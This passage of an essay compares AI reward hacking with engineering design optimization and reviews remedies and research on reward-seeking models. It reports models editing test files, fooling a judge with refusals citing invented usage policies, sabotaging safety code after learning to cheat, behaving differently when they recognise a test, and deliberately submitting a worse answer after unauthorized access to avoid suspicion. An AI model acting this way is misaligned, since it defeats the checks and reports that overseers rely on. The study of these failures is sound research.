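| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | |

Without a limit, every policy ended up worse than the trusted one. The occupancy limit prevented this in all five environments. It achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in traffic control and insulin dosing, but 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. Staying close to familiar behaviour can't make up for that omission. The results also somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which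 a developer normally can't do.

Developers can also just stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if the true reward is known to lie within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of numbers, so a reward becomes a direction in which to move. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

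$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\,\|\tilde R\|,$$

where $\|\tilde R\|$ is the length of the proxy's direction, counting only movements that are possible for a policy.

At first the search moves in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a limit on what policies can do, it turns to follow that limit and gains less proxy reward per unit of movement. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the rule stops the search once it is moving more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. A true reward 30 degrees on the other side of the proxy would then be more than 90 degrees from the direction of movement, so it would be falling.

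In 30,400 runs on small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other runs there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The rule also gives no protection if the real angle is larger than $\theta$. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Karwowski and colleagues don't really contradict this, since somebody must supply the angle before their rule can find a cautious stopping point. Tosca's first run on the stent had the same difficulty, since the right time to stop could be seen only from the separate score $Q$.

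The closest match in form to Sigmund's gradient filter is a penalty on steep gradients, tested by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their training maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $J$ for its proxy reward. They reason that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer's format greatly changes its score although its real quality barely changes. In one run, a small model learned school mathematics from a language model judge. The gradient grew suddenly just as the model began to fool the judge, and the true reward collapsed. The penalty prevented this, and it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. Unlike Sigmund's filter, it also belongs to a stated objective.

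Their theory does not cover a broad, gently sloping region where the proxy is wrong. The overlong summaries may lie in such a region, if each extra sentence raises the score a little.

Limiting how far a policy can move from a trusted one carries over best of the five repairs. Like filters, it protects against errors that nobody has individually identified, and Laidlaw and colleagues support their version with a proof and favourable experiments. The commonly used KL penalty is less convincing. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it as merely a form of early stopping, and Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers have dropped it for rewards based on fixed rules.

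Every such limit also restricts good unfamiliar behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that strong limits can stop a model from learning beyond the policy it started from. An engineer can set a filter's radius from the width of a cutting tool, but no similar measurement gives the right divergence. Part of the loss may be avoidable, though. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each divergence and found that best-of-$n$ sampling came close to it, while three common training methods fell well short.

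### Training for the worst plausible reward

The robust formulation removed false hinges by scoring each mechanism on its worst version. With an ensemble of reward models, the simplest equivalent is to use the lowest score. Coste and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the variance penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues generally found it inferior to the other ways of combining scores. It also has the same weakness when every model overrates an answer.

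Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the trusted policy. They looked for the policy that performs best under its worst-case reward in this set. Although the set is infinite, the worst case has a short formula.

Measure all rewards in standard deviations from their average under the trusted policy. Any reward in the set then equals $r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and could be anything. The policy's departure from the trusted one also splits into two parts. One part lies along the proxy and earns an average proxy reward of $m$. The rest has size $\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$, and the worst $Z$ points in exactly the opposite direction. The guaranteed reward is therefore

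$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

Suppose $r=0.7$ and two policies both earn a proxy reward of 0.8. If the first has moved $\chi^2=1$ from the trusted policy, it is at least 0.13 better than that policy, whatever the true reward is. If the second has moved $\chi^2=4$, it could be 0.75 worse. Laidlaw and colleagues' objective penalizes the whole movement, whereas this one penalizes only the part that doesn't raise the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues had already derived nearly the same objective from the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

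On the same five kinds of environment, the new method had better worst-case results than the occupancy limit and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language model test, it also beat an ensemble, which improved only slightly on the trusted policy's true reward. The worst-case comparison is a weak test because the method optimizes worst-case results, just as the robust inverter was bound to do well at a threshold included in its score. A better test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards for each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Policies trained for one correlation still had a higher and steadier average than those trained with the occupancy limit.

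Most of these possible rewards are absurd, and guarding against them can make a policy too cautious. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore tried limiting the set to weighted sums of known features, such as vehicle speed and acceleration, which gave better protection against rewards made from those features. When the evaluation included features missing from the training list, the narrower method lost much of its advantage, while the general one hardly changed. Similarly, Sigmund's inverter tolerated thinning but lost over half its movement when thickened.

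The correlation does not constrain rewards in situations that the trusted policy never meets, so the worst case there is unlimited. In theory this should keep the policy being trained away from them, but training relies on a neural network to detect unfamiliar situations, and some policies entered them anyway. Liu, Sun and Zheng left those runs out of the worst-case results and reported separately how often they occurred.

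The worst-case calculation transfers almost unchanged, but the range of possible errors is much harder to justify. A manufacturer can measure how much an etching process removes, whereas measuring $r$ would require the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### Adding rules and rubrics

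Engineers who wanted printable undersides added a rule about their angle, and the optimizer satisfied it by producing rows of useless teeth. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constrained reinforcement learning similarly moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. For language models, the added requirements are often written instructions or rubrics, which list criteria for a judge to apply.

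*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that got past an added rule. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the true judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies to score well with the smaller judges. Early runs produced answers designed to win high scores dishonestly, so the researchers added a rule against such answers to the judge's instructions, along with formatting safeguards.

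A policy based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B found another way to get very high scores from the judge. It refused the request, claimed that the request broke a usage policy, invented a usage policy to fit, and added an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The judge's instructions also asked for harmlessness, which may have made a well-argued refusal look like good behaviour.

Rubrics did not solve the problem either. Liu, Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write criteria for judges that score without reasoning first, but policies trained with those judges still did badly by gpt-oss-120b's own standard. A KL penalty did not improve results in these experiments, so the main runs omitted it.

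Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with an added requirement in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, but only after choosing its formula carefully. They studied judges that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Guessing gives the right choice half the time, and they found that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, so they added a bonus for critiques that made the same points as a person's.

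Wang and colleagues could measure the match between a critique and a person's points by recall, the share of the person's points that appear in the critique, or by F1, which also counts how many of the critique's points match. On 49 hand-checked examples, a version of recall was the most accurate measure, agreeing with the human labels 94% of the time. They chose a less compute-intensive F1 measure with 86% agreement, partly because training on recall tends to cause reward hacking.

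The likely reason is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the person makes two points and the judge lists 20, including those two. Its recall is a perfect 1, but only a tenth of its points match, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.1}{1+0.1}=0.18,$$

well below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. The most accurate measure of existing critiques was therefore a worse target for training, much like the 1962 formula for the clamped column.

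Wang and colleagues found that both judges they trained did better with the F1 bonus than with a reward for the correct choice alone. They measured this on preference data, so the result doesn't establish whether a policy trained against such a judge would find new exploits.

Adding rules carries over poorly to reward design as a protection against reward hacking. In topology optimization, a program can check a minimum bar width exactly, yet even exact rules produced useless teeth and trapped cavities. A rubric usually needs a language model to judge whether an answer satisfies it, so each new criterion adds its own evaluation errors.

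### Checking with a grader the search has not used

Pimanov and Oseledets found the weakness of their coarse designs by recomputing them on a mesh eight times finer. The equivalent in AI training is a held-out grader, which scores the finished policy but is not used to train it. Gao and colleagues needed such a comparison to plot their overoptimization curves, because the proxy score by itself kept rising.

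A held-out grader needs to make different errors from the training reward. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded their policies with a reward model that was larger than the ones used in training but had learned from the same preference data. They then repeated the comparison using PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those data. PaLM-2's grades showed more reward hacking, with policies getting worse as they moved further from the starting model. The larger reward model had shared some of the training models' errors and overrated the results. Similarly, reward models rated another model's highest-scoring answers much lower if they had been pretrained separately from it than if they shared its pretraining.

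In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the held-out grader, gpt-oss-120b, exposed the problem in one setup but not the other. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell. When the training judge reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, even though the policy had learned the invented refusals. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a third model that had taken no part in training. As the judge on a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the small policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the answers.

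The reasoning judges learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which was essential to their high scores but may also have passed on the weaknesses that the policy then exploited. GPT-4.1 may share those weaknesses, since OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b. Testing the judges beforehand gave little warning of this. After training, judges with and without reasoning were much closer in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, but they produced very different policies.

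Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to check a proxy before training on it. The developer samples answers from the starting model and scores each one with both the proxy $\tilde r$ and a trusted reward $r^*$. The gain in trusted reward from ideal training under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(r^*,\;\frac{e^{\tilde r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r/\lambda}]}\right),$$

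where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. If the answers that the proxy rates highest are good ones, the result is positive. In the paper's tests of the related case where both rewards are the same, about 1,000 answers per question were usually enough for a stable estimate. But 1,000 answers have a 90% chance of containing no example of a bug that affects one in 10,000, so the check could approve a proxy that training would then exploit.

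A held-out grader also loses its independence when developers use it repeatedly to choose between training runs. They then tend to choose policies the grader happens to overrate, just as the best of several noisily evaluated stent designs looked slightly better than it was.

Held-out grading is only a partial equivalent of mesh refinement, and it works best when the second grader was trained on different data and people also read some of the answers. Mesh refinement is more dependable because the finite element solution approaches the exact solution of the same equations, so an engineer can refine until the result stops changing. A larger or more elaborate grader is not guaranteed to get closer to what people want, and two graders that agree may both be wrong.

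## Where the comparison with structures fails

Engineers know which equations a loaded part obeys, so they can refine a mesh or estimate its error. Nobody has an equation for what people want from an AI system. Developers can collect more human judgements, but those can be wrong too, as they were when the simulated hand only seemed to grasp the ball.

### Load tests and behaviour tests

An engineer also gets a finished part to put in a testing machine, and a few tests go a long way. Under moderate loads most structures respond linearly, which means that the movements caused by separate loads add up. If the load $F_1$ causes the movements $U_1$ and the load $F_2$ causes $U_2$, then

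$$K^{-1}(aF_1+bF_2)=aU_1+bU_2$$

for any amounts $a$ and $b$. If loads can act at 20 places, each in one direction, 20 tests therefore give the movement under every mixture of them. Buckling and yielding don't add up in this way, so the engineer has to check them separately.

A policy follows no such rule. Suppose 20 features of a task might affect how an agent behaves, and each is either present or absent. That makes $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million, and an agent that behaves well with each feature alone may still misbehave when two are present together. Random sampling helps somewhat. An agent that misbehaves on 1% of tasks has only a 5% chance of behaving well on 300 random ones, so an agent that does behave well on all 300 probably has a lower rate of misbehaviour than that. But that rate applies to later tasks only if they come from the same mix as the 300.

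The comparison works better for tasks with checkable answers. A program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, which is a more exact check than any finite element model provides. The main remaining risk is that somebody has stated the wrong theorem.

Software tests are also exact, but an agent can sometimes get around them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded solutions that passed the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that both models learned to edit the test files. It also describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

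A bracket can't tamper with the machine that loads it. An exact check therefore removes this first difference only if the agent can't reach the checker and the check covers everything the user needs. These conditions are hard to meet for advice, writing or open-ended research.

### What training leaves behind

A bridge stays as built, apart from wear, while a policy keeps choosing actions in situations that its training didn't include. Two trusses can perform equally well under one load and differently under another, but an engineer can use the drawings to calculate in advance how each will respond to the new load. It is much harder to work out from a neural network's weights what rule it has learned.

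The risk that Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with imaginary red doors has also occurred in a real experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it does in new environments.

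A policy might learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training does not naturally produce this. In the most common methods, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a bin, for example, its network has been processing the trash, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the reward strengthens habits that connect those things. It does not strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already having them. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to pursue reward than to expect it to pursue blue walls because the room happened to be blue.

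Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with high reward, such as trash ending up in the bin. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce animals that pursue this above everything else. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms must find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice. For example, a robot could not try every possible action at least once, because it would soon destroy itself.

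The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It applies only to methods that adjust a policy directly. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is designed to pursue reward. According to the question page *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also conceded that a wide variety of tasks might strengthen an agent's thinking about reward, since such thinking would help with all of them. The essay did not analyse language models, which have usually been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

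### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for a related trait in language models that they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

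They therefore changed the belief by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as internal memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how a model responded.

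If the first copy then uses the style in a fraction $R_1$ of its answers and the second in a fraction $R_2$, the measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the models favoured the grader. The researchers tested the method on separate models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. That model had learned its preference least well, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

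They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, averaging the results over 14 coding tests. $\Delta$ rose during the run when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed in the other two.

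Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the assignment only by breaking that promise. The documents assigned one preference to the grader and the opposite one to OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the two rates.

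| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% rate of breaking its promise was about the same as before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% rate could have mistaken it for a commitment to keeping promises. The late version also depended more on the grader in a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports.

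These results weaken Turner's argument as applied to language models, because some versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about their graders, and reward can strengthen such thoughts once a model has them. The results don't directly refute Turner, whose essay is about agents that would reliably give up completing the task to get the reward. The measure also picks up models that please their grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

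It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond o3. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. The Olmo result is therefore a reason not to generalize from o3, but it doesn't make the o3 result less likely to be right.

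### More training situations may not help

When a structure fails under an unlisted load, an engineer adds a load case. Similarly, more varied training can remove some of a policy's wrong rules. For example, an agent that always runs right to reach a coin will stop earning rewards once the coin appears elsewhere. But a rule that works in every training situation remains, and following the grader may be such a rule. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that correctly anticipates its grader earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize.

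The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its mathematical toy model, enough diversity can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent can succeed at each kind of task in two equally good ways, through a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards. Each specific habit starts with a strength of 1, and the general habit starts at one ten-thousandth. The training budget is large enough to multiply a habit's strength by a million if the habit gets all of it. The general habit gets practice on every task, but with $N$ kinds of task, each specific habit gets only $1/N$ of the budget. The final strengths are

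$$\text{specific: } 10^{6/N},\qquad \text{general: } 10^{-4}\times10^{6}=100.$$

| Kinds of task | Each specific habit | General habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 100 |

With more than three kinds of task, the general habit is stronger than the others everywhere, although it never earned more reward. If it had started below one in a million, it would have stayed weaker no matter how varied the tasks were. Neither this calculation nor the essay's model shows how strong the general habit is in a real model, so for now the hypothesis is a reason to measure reward-seeking when training becomes more varied. The rise in o3 is consistent with the hypothesis, but the experiment compared stages of one run and did not vary the mix of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces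 a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Exploits that spread

An exploit in a structure affects other areas of the same part. When Tosca relieved the stent's surfaces, for example, strain built up in the fixed patches beside them. Forces transmit these effects, and a new calculation reveals them. In a trained model, learning one exploit can change behaviour on unrelated tasks.

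The main evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), an Anthropic study. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success.

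The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also started to misbehave in other settings. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful goals by appearing to behave well. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

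Preventing the cheating stopped misbehaviour from spreading, and more varied safety training also helped. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Changing one line of the instructions in this way reduced the model's misbehaviour elsewhere by 75 to 90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time.

The researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work, so these percentages don't estimate what ordinary training produces. The percentages do show that the same exploit can have very different consequences depending on what the instructions permit. No structural repair works this way, because a checkerboard's stiffness doesn't depend on whether the engineer approves of it.

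A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, suggests how the spread might work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Let $\pi_t(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ at training step $t$, and let $s(a)$ be 1 if the answer displays some trait and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the change in the trait's average level $T$ is

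$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_t},\;s\right).$$

Training makes a trait more common when it makes the answers that display the trait more likely, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. In one constructed test, researchers linked traits to answer quality to different degrees and rewarded quality. Traits that tended to accompany good answers became more common, those that accompanied bad answers became less common, and any that no answer displayed could not change.

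Suppose that a coding task is too hard to solve honestly, and 10% of a model's answers pass by cheating. Suppose also that 90% of the cheating answers show a disregard for what the user wants, compared with 5% of the others. At first, 13.5% of all answers show this disregard. If training doubles the share of cheating answers to 20%, the figure rises to 22%, even though nobody has rewarded the disregard itself. If all answers end up cheating, it reaches 90%.

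If the instructions permit the cheat, using it no longer requires disregard for the user. The trait might then appear in 5% of cheating answers too, and it would stay at 5% no matter how common the cheat became. This would explain why inoculation works, but the example assumes the link that an experiment would have to measure.

Redwood's two cheating models provide separate evidence of spread. Højmark and colleagues gave them the documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing test files. On short programming tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used one of the styles by an average of 33 percentage points when the grader's preference was switched. The version that had learned to cheat changed by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The effect also increased in most of the other tests, but not in the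 promise-breaking test for Kimi. Learning to edit test files had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

Inoculation also has limits. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others that found common remedies of this kind can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it.

### How far good behaviour spreads

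If training on one exploit can make a model worse elsewhere, training on good behaviour might make it better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

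Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. Similarly, a truss optimized for one load can be useless under another. But learning to give good advice also improved what the model did when it had to act, which has no structural counterpart because stiffening one bridge does nothing for a different bridge.

Reward-seeking may limit how far such training carries over. If developers train against a model's bad behaviour, the model may learn only that this behaviour loses reward in that setting. Højmark and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They mention preliminary support from an earlier study, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

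### Tests that a model can recognize

A bracket bends by the same amount in a laboratory as in an engine if the load and temperature are the same. A language model, however, can respond to signs that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can often recognize an evaluation.

Models that suspect a test sometimes also behave differently because of it. Højmark and colleagues gave models open choices between a grader's preference and a user's. GPT-5.5 treated one such choice as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on a preview version of Claude Mythos, in which the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

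A small amount of such behaviour can make a test nearly useless. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, it misbehaves in only 1% of them, and there is a 37% chance that 100 tests will show no misbehaviour. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1%, but the estimate would get no closer to 20%. Penalizing visible misconduct may not help either, because the model may learn to hide it.

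Researchers can try to get around this by making tests look more like real work, or by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than a correlation that the representation affected what the model did. Examining internal activity is similar to attaching a strain gauge to a loaded part, but a gauge measures a quantity with a known meaning, whereas researchers first have to work out what a pattern of activity in a network represents.

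The invented documents also avoid the problem by changing what a model believes about its grader before the test. The prompt then doesn't have to state a preference that would reveal the test's purpose. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide the preferences being tested.
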